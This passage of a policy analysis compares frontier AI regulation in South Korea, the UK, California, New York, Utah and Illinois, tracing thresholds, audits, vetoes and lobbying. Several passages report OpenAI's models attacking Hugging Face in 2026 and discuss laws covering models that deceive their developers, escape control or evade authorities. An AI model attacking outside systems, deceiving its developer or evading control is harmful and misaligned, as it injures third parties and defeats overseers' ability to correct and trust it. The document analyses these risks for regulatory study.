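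The AI Basic Act largely promotes the AI industry, which helps explain the vote. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* lists support for research, data infrastructure, training, start-ups and overseas expansion. The Act's regulations cover "high-impact" AI in sensitive fields, transparency for generative AI, and safety duties for "high-performance" AI. A system can fall into more than one category.

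Article 32 imposes duties on high-performance AI systems trained with more than a set amount of cumulative compute. Legislators left that amount to a presidential decree, which the government can amend without a new vote. The Ministry of Science and ICT set it at 10^26 FLOP, the figure used by the American states and ten times the EU's. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* lists two further conditions. The system must use cutting-edge technology, and it must pose a risk that could significantly affect people's safety or basic rights. A model above 10^26 FLOP could therefore be exempt if the ministry did not consider it risky enough, whereas the EU presumes the risk from compute alone.

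In South Korea, a covered developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and have a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) also lists user protection measures and government reporting as duties. Foreign companies without an office in the country must appoint a local agent. The Act does not require an outside audit or official approval before release.

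The ministry presented its draft decree on September 8, 2025, under the slogan "minimum necessary regulation", according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*. Most of the recorded objections came from technology groups. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, called compute thresholds blunt and recommended rules based on performance. CCIA (2025), a trade association for large technology companies, objected mainly to the transparency duties, the definition of high-impact AI and impact assessments. In December, the ministry kept the draft largely as it was and refused to suspend the duties, but promised to hold off on fines, according to Yoo's *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (2025).

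The Act and the decree took effect on January 22, 2026. Nobody can be fined yet, because the government promised a grace period of at least a year, which it said it might extend. Asia News Network reported that the ministry would not investigate companies or impose sanctions during that period, but AlgeriaTech's *What the Law Actually Says* says that only fines are on hold, until January 22, 2027, and that the ministry can still inspect companies and order a service to stop. Both can be true if the ministry has kept its legal powers but promised not to use them.

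South Korea's fines are small even after the grace period. Officials can fine a company up to 30 million won, about $20,000, and only if it ignores an order to correct a violation. Illinois can fine a company fifty times as much for a first offence. The power to suspend a service is a more serious threat to a large developer than the fine.

### United Kingdom: a testing institute without a statute

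Britain set up an institute to test AI models before its government promised AI legislation. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, when it hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park where leading developers agreed to cooperate with government testing. Ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025, and it now has more than 100 technical specialists. It has no statutory right of access to models, so developers grant access by agreement and can withdraw it.

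Labour, then in opposition, proposed to make some of this cooperation compulsory. In February 2024, Peter Kyle, who later became technology secretary, promised a statutory code that would require companies to share their test results. Bird & Bird's *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech* also quotes the party's manifesto, which pledged binding rules for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Labour won the July 2024 election. That month's King's Speech, which set out the government's plans for the session of Parliament, said ministers would seek to establish appropriate legislation, a weaker promise than naming a bill.

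Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill* describes the first plan, a narrow bill that would have required companies to submit their large language models to AISI for evaluation and given the institute the legal footing it lacked. Ministers expected to have a draft by the end of 2024 but did not publish one. After Donald Trump returned to office, they held the bill back to stay close to his administration and because they feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies.

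In 2025, the government replaced the narrow plan with a plan for a broader bill covering safety and copyright. Including copyright brought in a second dispute, because musicians, publishers and other rights holders were already fighting AI companies over training data. The broader bill did not appear either. The King's Speech of May 13, 2026, announced 37 bills but, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*, no further regulation of AI. One of the bills would let companies test innovative products under temporarily relaxed rules.

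Incidents that summer, including the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, put the subject back on the agenda. In August, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said the government would consider legislation if voluntary arrangements stopped protecting the public. He also said that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to nearly every major Western frontier model, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*.

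The Trump administration, which had begun reviewing models before release, put that access at risk by blocking testers outside the United States from new ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament on October 12 that ministers had spent weeks negotiating with the companies and the American government to keep access, and that AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon and other new models. Later that month, the government promised the institute another £120 million, giving it more money and staff but no right of access.

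Narayan's statement included plans for incident response and cyber defence but no AI bill. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objected in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the statement offered "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

### The bill in late 2026

By early December 2026 the UK still had no government bill on frontier AI, and supporters of legislation had turned to other bills. In September, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced one, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, to prohibit artificial superintelligence, defined by its ability to overpower or evade the British authorities. Bills from individual MPs seldom become law without government support, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* described this one as unlikely to get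 much further.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill had better prospects because ministers were sponsoring it. It mainly covers essential services, such as hospitals and water companies, but the House of Lords added a clause on AI agents. The clause's reach is disputed. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it as giving ministers broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a power to gather information after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent, and says the minister could not immediately give MPs an example. Miller's company monitors AI agents and so has a commercial interest in stricter rules, but the narrower reading is closer to what ministers had said they wanted. Lord Tarassenko proposed separate amendments on statutory powers for AISI. The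 bill had not become law by the end of November.

A House of Commons committee asked for much more that month, proposing an AI Safety and Security Bill for the next session, with a regulator separate from AISI that could demand independent checks of developers' claims, pause risky training and prohibit a release. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* summarises the committee's reasons, including that companies use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. The power to prohibit a release would go beyond Labour's original plan and come close to licensing.

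Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, seemed to be moving in that direction. On November 30, he told MPs that a cyberattack on the benefits department had involved AI tools, and read out a letter from AISI warning that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. He created a cabinet committee on AI and promised to seek a "Manchester Compact" through Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20. But 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* asks companies to be transparent and offers them AISI's help, without requiring them to accept it.

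On December 6, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, explained why the government was holding back from a law forcing AI developers to accept independent tests. In Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, he argues that such a law could leave Britain without access to models built in the United States and China, and that rules are pointless with "no one to regulate".

The American block had shown weeks earlier that the risk is real. But Britain lost that access without passing any such law, so voluntary cooperation did not protect it. The EU has imposed duties on the same developers since August 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed its Code of Practice instead of leaving. Britain is a smaller market, however, and AISI wants access to models before their release. A company can refuse that and still sell the finished product.

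### How far the American theories travel

| Country | Who set the agenda | Who could block the measure | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | The CAC, by extending its own registry | Other state agencies | About four months from draft rules to force |
| South Korea | Legislators for the Act; the science ministry for the threshold | The National Assembly for the Act; the government for the decree | 13 months from vote to force, and at least 25 to the first possible fine |
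| United Kingdom | Labour's manifesto, then incidents and pressure from MPs and peers | Ministers, who control most of Parliament's time | More than two years since the promise, with no bill |

Punctuated equilibrium explains part of the Chinese case. ChatGPT changed what officials thought AI could do to public debate, and a major rule followed within months. The strict prediction was that licensing advances only after a focusing event and a change of venue, but the venue did not change. The CAC already ran a registry and turned it into something closer to a permit. As with the American export rule for model weights, an agency extended a power it already had. Baumgartner and Jones's emphasis on outsiders taking an issue to a new venue doesn't explain that kind of change.

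Coalition theory is harder to test in China because outsiders have no minutes or public votes to examine. The April 2023 draft was stricter than the final Measures, which seven agencies issued together and which exempted research and services not offered to the public. Officials responsible for economic growth may have argued with officials responsible for censorship, or the CAC may simply have listened to companies and academics who criticised the draft.

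The South Korean threshold is a better test of the prediction that a threshold passes only when a former opponent gains from it. Technology groups failed to get the threshold removed, but they won a delay in fines, and the law includes many provisions for government support of the industry. The earlier definition of a gain left out subsidies, but companies presumably value grants as well as exemptions. If subsidies count, the Korean case fits the prediction. The prediction is still not much use here, because few people seem to have opposed the threshold strongly enough to need winning over.

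Britain is the hardest case for Kingdon's theory. By November 2026 it had a visible problem, ready proposals and a prime minister who had made AI a personal priority, but still no dedicated AI bill. The AI clause in the cyber bill is what a partly open policy window might produce, and a wider law may yet follow. But Burnham had a parliamentary majority and, unlike Biden, didn't need the opposition's votes. Separate institutions that can block change explain much of what happens in Washington, but little of this delay.

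Stigler's argument about business influence fits Britain better if it is extended to include foreign governments. Companies did not need to defeat a bill by lobbying, because ministers expected them or the American government to withhold models and drafted no law that might provoke them. In Stigler's account, firms influence the government that regulates them, but in Britain's case a foreign government could also cut off the supply of models. None of the theories developed from American politics includes such an actor, because the United States has never depended on another country for its frontier models.

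## California, 2024: SB 1047 passes the legislature and is vetoed

The industry's allies warned that companies would leave California, much as British ministers had feared that American companies would withhold their models. By Governor Gavin Newsom's count, the state had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, so a California law could bind developers that Congress had not regulated.

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024. The bill combined safety rules for the largest AI models with CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. Three groups sponsored it, which in California means they helped shape and promote it. They were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which focused on catastrophic risks from AI, the youth organisation Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, a progressive nonprofit.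 Astral Codex Ten, a blog that backed SB 1047 and drew on anonymous sources among the bill's supporters, credits Economic Security California Action with the idea of CalCompute.

### What the early bill required

The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), describes the bill as it stood in March. The bill then covered any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, the figure in Biden's order, and any other model likely to perform as well on common benchmarks.

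Before training, the developer had to decide whether it could rule out a "hazardous capability". This meant that the model would make certain harms much easier to cause, such as a weapon that killed many people or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. A developer that could rule this out certified it to the state under penalty of perjury. One that could not had to:

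- protect the model against theft and misuse;
- be able to shut it down completely;
- write a safety protocol, follow it and send it to the state;
- test the model after training;
- refrain from training or releasing it while an unreasonable risk of disaster remained.

A new Frontier Model Division in the state's technology department would have reviewed the paperwork, written guidance and accredited auditors, but it would have had no power to approve or refuse a model. Developers would have judged the risk themselves, and the attorney general could have sued if there was harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Penalties could have reached 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. A developer that had spent $200 million, excluding labour, could have owed up to $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for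 a later one, far above the maximums in the later Illinois law.

The bill also covered companies that rent out large computing clusters. They would have to identify customers who bought enough compute to train a covered model, keep records for seven years and be able to cut those customers off. The federal government had proposed a similar identity check for foreign customers a few days before Wiener introduced the bill.

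### Which amendments answered which objections

Legislators rewrote much of this between April and August. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) explains the June changes, and Kohler's *All Eyes on Sacramento* (2024) describes the version the legislature passed.

| Objection | Change |
|---|---|
| The rules could catch small companies | By June, a covered model also had to cost more than $100 million to train, and the benchmark test was gone |
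| A developer had to vouch for a model before it existed | In June, the committee dropped the early certification and made every covered developer assess its model after training |
| Nobody can shut down copies on other people's computers | In June, the committee limited the shutdown duty to training and to copies the developer controls |
| Developers could answer for other people's modifications | The final bill treated anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model as its developer |
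| Engineers could go to prison over a wrong prediction | The final bill had no criminal penalties for perjury |
| The state could punish companies before any harm | The final bill limited civil penalties to a few situations, including actual harm to people or property |

The California Chamber of Commerce had called the early certification a catch-22, because a developer must train a model to find out what it can do. The committee largely accepted this objection. The objection about prison was weaker, because perjury means knowingly swearing to something false, so an honest mistake would not have qualified. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, a campaign page from the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, warned of up to four years in prison for developers who failed to foresee every misuse.

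The problem of modified models was harder to solve. In June, the bill kept the original developer responsible until somebody else had fine-tuned the model with 3 x 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the compute used to train the smallest covered model. The committee's staff noted that OpenAI's models start to behave differently after fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens, whereas GPT-4's original training reportedly used 13 trillion. Compute for a given model rises in proportion to the tokens, so the ratio is:

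(1.3 x 10^13) ÷ (2 x 10^5) = 6.5 x 10^7

A third party could change a model's behavior using about one 65-millionth of its original training compute, and the model's developer would still be responsible for the modified version. Changing the limit to $10 million did not solve this, since a small modification costs almost nothing.

Some changes made the bill stricter. Early versions left audits largely to the developer's judgement, but the June version would have barred anyone from releasing a covered model from 2028 without a certificate of compliance from a state-accredited auditor. The committee denied that it was creating a "state-sponsored licensing regime". The measure was not quite licensing, since a private auditor would issue the certificate, but a developer without one still could not have released its model. The final bill required the developer to hire an outside auditor every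 year and send the attorney general a statement of compliance.

August amendments removed the Frontier Model Division from the bill. The final version gave enforcement to the attorney general and some duties, such as updating the compute threshold, to the existing Government Operations Agency. It kept a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. It also required "reasonable care" to avoid disasters instead of the stronger "reasonable assurance" that none would happen. Kohler reports that some advocates thought changes like this one had left a watered-down compromise.

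### The votes

The Senate first passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 on May 21, according to LegiScan's *Votes*. Two Assembly committees then approved it by 8 to 0 and 9 to 1. The full Assembly passed it by 48 to 16 on August 28, according to the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024). Seven Democrats voted against it, and two Republicans voted for it.

Other sources give different counts for the Assembly vote. CalMatters (2024) reported 48 to 15, Wiener's press release on the Assembly vote gave 49 to 15, and the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) reported 41 to 9. A bill needs 41 votes to pass the 80-seat Assembly, so the newspaper probably used a count taken before everyone had voted.

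The Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments on August 29. CalMatters' transcript *Senate Floor* shows that Wiener spoke for under a minute, nobody debated the bill, and the chair announced a vote of 29 to 9. The final tally was 30 to 9, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, a copy of the Wikipedia article on Kris Yotam's wiki. A senator probably added a vote after the announcement.

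Opposition in the Senate grew from one vote to nine while the bill was getting weaker. Most of the lobbying came after May. In April, the Judiciary Committee listed several technology companies and labour organisations in support, and only the Chamber of Progress and a coalition of industry associations in opposition. By September, according to Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*, more than 150 organisations and individuals opposed the bill, and opponents outnumbered supporters by more than three to one in a Senate analysis. A tally like this counts Google and a two-person start-up equally, so it is better evidence of how well the opponents organised than of how many people agreed with them.

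### Two coalitions

Supporters believed that advanced models could soon help people cause disasters, and that companies would not take enough precautions unless the law made them. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks, both endorsed the bill. So did the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI. Anthropic, which had asked for changes and got some of them, told Newsom in August that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The company expected serious misuse to become possible within one to three years.

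Opponents included Google, Meta, OpenAI, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and most of the technology trade groups. They thought the law should punish harmful uses of AI, not regulate its development. OpenAI added that national security was the federal government's responsibility. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, predicted that developers would not build on open models that somebody else might have to shut down. Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren, Democratic members of Congress from California, also opposed the bill. Lofgren thought it neglected proven harms, such as deepfakes and discrimination, in favor of hypothetical ones.

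Opponents of the bill had money, lobbyists and friends in Congress, while supporters had Wiener, the committee chair Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, two of the best-known scientists in the field, and public opinion. After a dispute over loaded wording in an opponents' poll, people from both sides agreed on neutral wording. Californians then favoured the bill by 62 percent to 25, according to Astral Codex Ten. But few people base their vote on AI policy, and a governor has to worry more about an angry industry than about a mildly disappointed public.

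Neither coalition shared beliefs to the degree that Sabatier and Weible's definition requires. The policy analyst Dean Ball, an opponent, wrote that some of the actors who campaigned for the bill dismissed the idea of catastrophic risk and simply disliked AI. Among the bill's opponents, some open-source advocates called it a plot by the largest companies to crush competition, although three of those companies were fighting it. The Chamber of Progress, whose founder used to work at Google, made this accusation on its campaign page.

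The split among developers helps test the business-power theory, because Anthropic and OpenAI sell much the same product. Anthropic's support matched its earlier warnings about risk. Musk's support also fit his earlier views, since he had signed a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. OpenAI's opposition is harder to explain by belief, because Altman had asked the US Senate for licensing, a much heavier burden, only fifteen months before. OpenAI could answer that Altman had asked for a federal licence, not a state law. But no federal law was in prospect, and Wiener said he would welcome one strong enough to replace his own.

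### Newsom's reasons

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, a day before the deadline. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and accepted that a state might have to act without Congress. But he argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system without considering whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

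These objections support opposite changes to the law, because covering dangerous small models would mean regulating more developers and sparing harmless uses would mean regulating fewer.

Supporters thought the argument about small models was insincere. Astral Codex Ten doubted that anybody believed it, since opponents had spent months demanding that the bill leave small developers alone. But Sara Hooker had made a similar argument that year, and Biden's order had a separate, much lower threshold for biological models, which SB 1047 lacked. The Government Operations Agency could have lowered the bill's compute threshold, but only legislators could have changed the $100 million minimum, so a cheap model would have stayed exempt however dangerous it was.

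The legislative history does make the objection look odd, however. The March version would have covered smaller models that performed as well as the largest ones. Legislators took that test out and added the cost minimum, which reassured small developers, and the governor then complained that the bill overlooked small models. (The March test would still have missed a specialised biology model that did badly on general benchmarks.)

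On the second objection, Astral Codex Ten asked how a law on uses would stop a terrorist group that modified an open model to build a weapon, since the group would be unlikely to obey it. This is the best argument for rules on developers, but it doesn't show that a developer's precautions would work once the weights were public, which was the point Bengio and Li disagreed on. thezvi, a newsletter that went through the message line by line, argued that the standards were not stringent at all and that the bill mostly required companies to have a safety policy, publish it and follow it.

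Wiener protested that the veto left developers with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", according to Michigan Public (2024). He was right about restrictions, but developers of the largest models still had to report to the Commerce Department under Biden's executive order, which remained in force for another four months.

### Explaining the veto

Supporters of the bill mostly blamed lobbying for the veto. Astral Codex Ten points to Ron Conway, a technology investor who gave $200,000 to help Newsom survive a 2021 recall election and reportedly lobbied against the bill. It also names two other wealthy opponents, Reid Hoffman and Garry Tan. This shows that opponents had access to the governor, but not that they changed his decision, and the account comes from the bill's supporters.

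Newsom may not have needed persuading to veto the bill. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the Chamber of Progress, had predicted a veto because he thought the governor saw technology as the "crown jewel" of the state's economy. According to Pluribus News, two other Democratic governors resisted AI bills that year. Jared Polis reluctantly signed Colorado's, and Ned Lamont of Connecticut blocked one by threatening a veto. Newsom also vetoed a bill to stop public agencies from replacing call-centre workers with AI, calling it premature in a message reprinted in the California State Senate's *Senate Supplemental File* (2024). These cases suggest that governors, who answer for jobs and tax revenue across a whole state, are more cautious than legislators about regulating AI, whoever is lobbying them.

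The theory that Newsom vetoed the bill with the presidency in mind is harder to test. Commentators already expected him to run in 2028. A candidate needs rich donors but also voters, and the bill was popular with voters, so ambition could have pushed him to sign the bill or to veto it.

Experts disagreed, and Newsom used their disagreement to justify delay, asking for rules based on "empirical evidence and science". The disagreement is less likely to have caused the veto. On the same day, he announced a working group on future rules that Li would help lead. Fortune (2024) noted that Li had been a vocal opponent of the bill and that her AI start-up had raised $230 million. A governor undecided between the experts could have chosen a more neutral figure.

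SB 1047 had real defects, including the fixed cost minimum and the unclear responsibility for modified models. But in his veto message, Newsom mainly objected to regulating by size and didn't mention most of what opponents had attacked, such as liability, audits, the shutdown duty and the effect on open models. A year later he signed Wiener's SB 53, which has the same 10^26 threshold but no audits, shutdown duty or new liability for disasters. Newsom could therefore accept a compute threshold, and the burden on companies is a better explanation for the veto. It also fits both the lobbying and the governor's concern for the state's economy.

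### A veto and the coalition framework

The advocacy coalition framework describes the fight in the legislature well. Amendments changed secondary matters, such as penalties, thresholds and the choice of agency, and won over Anthropic but hardly anyone who rejected state control over model development. The "devil shift" is also easy to find. Supporters described, mostly as a joke, a governor who took bribes, and the Chamber of Progress called the bill science fiction.

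The framework is less useful for explaining the veto, because it sorts people by belief and Governor Newsom didn't clearly belong to either coalition. His message endorsed the supporters' main beliefs, but his decision gave the opponents the result they wanted. Sabatier and Weible expect the dominant coalition to have more of its members in positions of authority. By that measure the supporters were dominant, since they won every recorded vote, but they lost because a single official could reject the bill.

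Overriding a veto in California takes two-thirds of each house, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. The bill had three votes more than it needed in the Senate but was six short in the Assembly, and the legislature had not overridden any governor for more than forty years. In practice, opponents who had lost in both houses needed to persuade only the governor.

The veto also leaves the predictions about thresholds and business power mostly untested. A compute threshold passed both houses over the objections of most large developers, but it didn't become law. The largest developers also weren't united against the bill, since Anthropic had come to favor it.

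Afterwards, some supporters talked of joining unions and campaigners against disinformation to pass something much broader. Ball urged them instead to break SB 1047 into smaller bills on audits, whistleblower protection and transparency. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law with provisions on whistleblower protection and transparency, but not audits.

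## US states, 2025 and 2026: from transparency laws to annual audits

In May 2025, eight months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the House passed a large tax and spending bill with a clause that barred states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. Senators tied the ban to federal broadband money to satisfy budget rules, then negotiated over a five-year version with exceptions for subjects such as child safety. That deal fell apart, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause. Opposition was weaker than the margin suggests, because Ted Cruz, who had led the push for the ban, voted to remove it once the deal had failed.

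In December, after Republicans had failed to put a similar ban into the annual defence bill, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. The order told the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy, according to BakerHostetler's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* (2026). The task force started work on January 9, 2026, but it cannot overturn a state law by itself. According to Baker Botts, the Commerce Department must first identify a law and refer it to the task force. The Justice Department must then win in court.

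The first case began on April 9, when Elon Musk's xAI sued to block a Colorado law against bias in automated decisions such as hiring. The Justice Department joined the suit later that month. Proskauer (2026) describes this as apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order. The order had named no other state law. *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (Axios, 2026) reports that the department did not tell reporters whether the case was the task force's work. Colorado's law does not target frontier models, so more than three months after the task force's launch, the federal government had not gone to court against a frontier AI law. The White House had by then opposed a frontier bill in Utah, in a memo to legislators.

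### California: an expert report and a narrower law

The working group that Newsom announced with his veto published its final report in June 2025. The report took no position on any bill but recommended more disclosure by developers, outside assessment of their models, a system for reporting incidents, and protection for whistleblowers. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) quotes the group's view that "transparency and independent risk assessment are essential" if commercial incentives are to serve the public. Supporters of a new bill could now cite a report that the governor had commissioned from a group that included opponents of SB 1047.

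Scott Wiener's SB 53 began that January as a short bill on whistleblowers and public computing. In July, Wiener added safety duties based on the report, including independent audits from 2030. Legislators had removed the audits by September. The *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)* lists that change among several made "to address opposition concerns". Legislators also raised the revenue threshold for the heaviest duties from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covered, and the Department of Technology will instead send the legislature recommendations every year.

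The final law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, to summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new frontier model, and to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger.

Legislators defined that last duty narrowly. The theft of a model's weights or the loss of control over a model counts as an incident only if it leads to death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model, the developer would have nothing to report until somebody was hurt. After its models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI could argue that it owed California no report, since nobody was injured. Injury is not required when a model deceives its own developer in a way that raises the risk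 of catastrophe.

Even after these cuts, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed it unless legislators amended it further. The committee's staff warned that some groups might not have had time to react to the latest text. Anthropic was the only frontier developer among the listed supporters. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

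### New York: two versions of the RAISE Act

Assembly member Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, wanted developers to have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who point out risks, and disclose serious incidents. The bill as introduced in March 2025 required all four. According to the New York State Senate's copy, a large developer would have had to hire an auditor every year, starting as soon as the law took effect.

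The legislature dropped the second and third items before it passed the bill in June. Bores's office said that existing labour law already covered most of what the whistleblower section would have protected. The New York State Senate's text of the passed bill was still tougher than SB 53 in other respects. It barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also covered some models trained by distillation, the technique that let DeepSeek match much larger models with little training compute.

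MultiState reports that Governor Kathy Hochul threatened to veto the bill unless legislators replaced its entire text with that of California's SB 53. The compromise took most of its wording from the California law. Andrews, writing for the privacy association IAPP, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that Hochul's approval memo listed her concerns. Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025, on condition that legislators make the agreed changes, and signed the amendments on March 27, 2026.

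The amendments removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and the rules on distilled models, and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Bores kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California. New York also created an office in its Department of Financial Services to administer the law, funded by the large developers. The amendments made the law stricter in one respect by lowering the number of deaths or serious injuries that count as a catastrophe from 100 to more than 50.

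The New York State Senate's amended text of the RAISE Act requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess risk and to report how far outside evaluators were involved, but not to hire any. Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight* tells clients that the act requires an annual independent audit, which was true of the bill as introduced but not of the version that passed in June 2025. Latham & Watkins (2026) says that the Illinois audit has "no analog in California or New York law". MultiState describes the Department of Financial Services' power to write regulations as covering further reporting and publication, so a duty to hire auditors would probably need another statute.

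Bores's audit requirement failed in the legislature, months before Governor Hochul began to bargain. She is responsible for the loss of both the release ban and the larger fines.

### Utah: a Republican bill and a one-sentence memo

Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House and a former Google employee, introduced HB 286 in January 2026. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) followed SB 53 closely, with the same compute and revenue thresholds, safety plans and 15-day reporting deadline. It did not require audits.

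Fiefia also added protections for children. Large developers would have had to publish a child protection plan and report incidents in which their chatbot caused a child serious harm, if the chatbot had at least a million monthly users and was likely to attract minors. The bill also defined critical safety incidents more broadly, counting the theft of model weights even if nobody was hurt. The Libertas Institute, a free-market group in Utah, objected that the bill went beyond the California and New York laws and would be very hard to comply with.

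A Utah House committee unanimously approved HB 286 in late January. On February 5, House leaders "circled" the bill, the Utah term for postponing a vote, according to the action log in FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026). A week later, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs opposed it in a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), calling it "an unfixable bill" that conflicts with the administration's AI agenda. The memo gives no legal argument.

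HB 286 never left the House or got a final vote. BillTrack50 (2026) shows that on March 6 it went into the file of bills not passed. Some accounts, including Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), mistakenly place its death in the state Senate, perhaps because the memo went to the Senate majority leader.

The White House's role in the bill's failure is less clear. Melissa McKay, a child safety advocate in Utah, told reporters that the memo had created enough confusion to doom the bill, according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026). But leaders had postponed the vote a week before the memo, over what Deseret News (2026) calls unresolved questions. Senate Majority Leader Kirk Cullimore, who had sponsored most of Utah's earlier AI laws, thought the state should regulate the products people use, not the underlying technology.

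The timing doesn't rule out White House influence either. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on February 15 that officials had spent two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill, so private pressure began at about the time leaders postponed the vote. Most likely, the bill was already in trouble with leaders of Fiefia's own party, and the memo removed any reason for them to rescue it. The House speaker said members understood the administration's concerns and would keep studying the subject. He promised to advance another of Fiefia's bills, which regulated how chatbots treat their users.

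On March 3, more than 50 Republican legislators from 22 states wrote to Trump asking him to ease the pressure, as Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) reports. They pointed to exceptions in his own order, which told officials drafting a federal law not to override state protections for children. The letter didn't save the bill, and Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* (2026) found AI legislation stuck in other Republican-led states that month. In Florida, the House speaker refused to bring up AI bills that the Republican governor wanted. Despite defying the White House, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary in June with 69.5 percent of the vote.

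### Illinois: the audit clause returns

Illinois legislators passed SB 315 in less than three weeks. The bill had sat since January 2025 as a placeholder titled "Business-Tech", a common way to reserve a bill number in Illinois. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists the first of four rewrites on May 11, 2026. The Senate passed the rewritten bill 52 to 5 on May 21, and the House passed it 110 to 0 on May 27. The sponsors included the Republican leaders of both chambers. Jacobson and colleagues had expected agreement between the parties on AI to become rarer as the industry organised, but SB 315 passed the House unopposed despite being much more demanding than the bills they studied.

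Most of the Illinois text comes from California and New York. It uses their definition of a catastrophic risk, a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage. The 72-hour reporting deadline and the disclosure statement come from New York.

The audit clause's central phrase, "perform an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this section", had already appeared in the final version of California's SB 1047 and then in New York's RAISE Act as introduced. All three bills also required the lead auditor's signature and made the developer keep the full report for years after it stopped offering the model. The California legislature passed SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it. A New York committee removed the clause from the RAISE Act, and a third state later enacted the clause.

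Illinois legislators improved the audit requirement. SB 315 requires the auditor to follow generally accepted auditing standards and to have access to technical experts in frontier model safety. It also includes the financial independence rules described earlier, which New York's first draft lacked. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The 2028 start gives the AI safety community about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026).

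The fines for skipping an audit are small relative to a developer's revenue. A developer that refused audits five years in a row would owe at most $13 million under the Act, if each missed year counted as one violation. For the smallest company covered, that is about half a percent of five years' revenue, though the publicity might cost it more than the fines.

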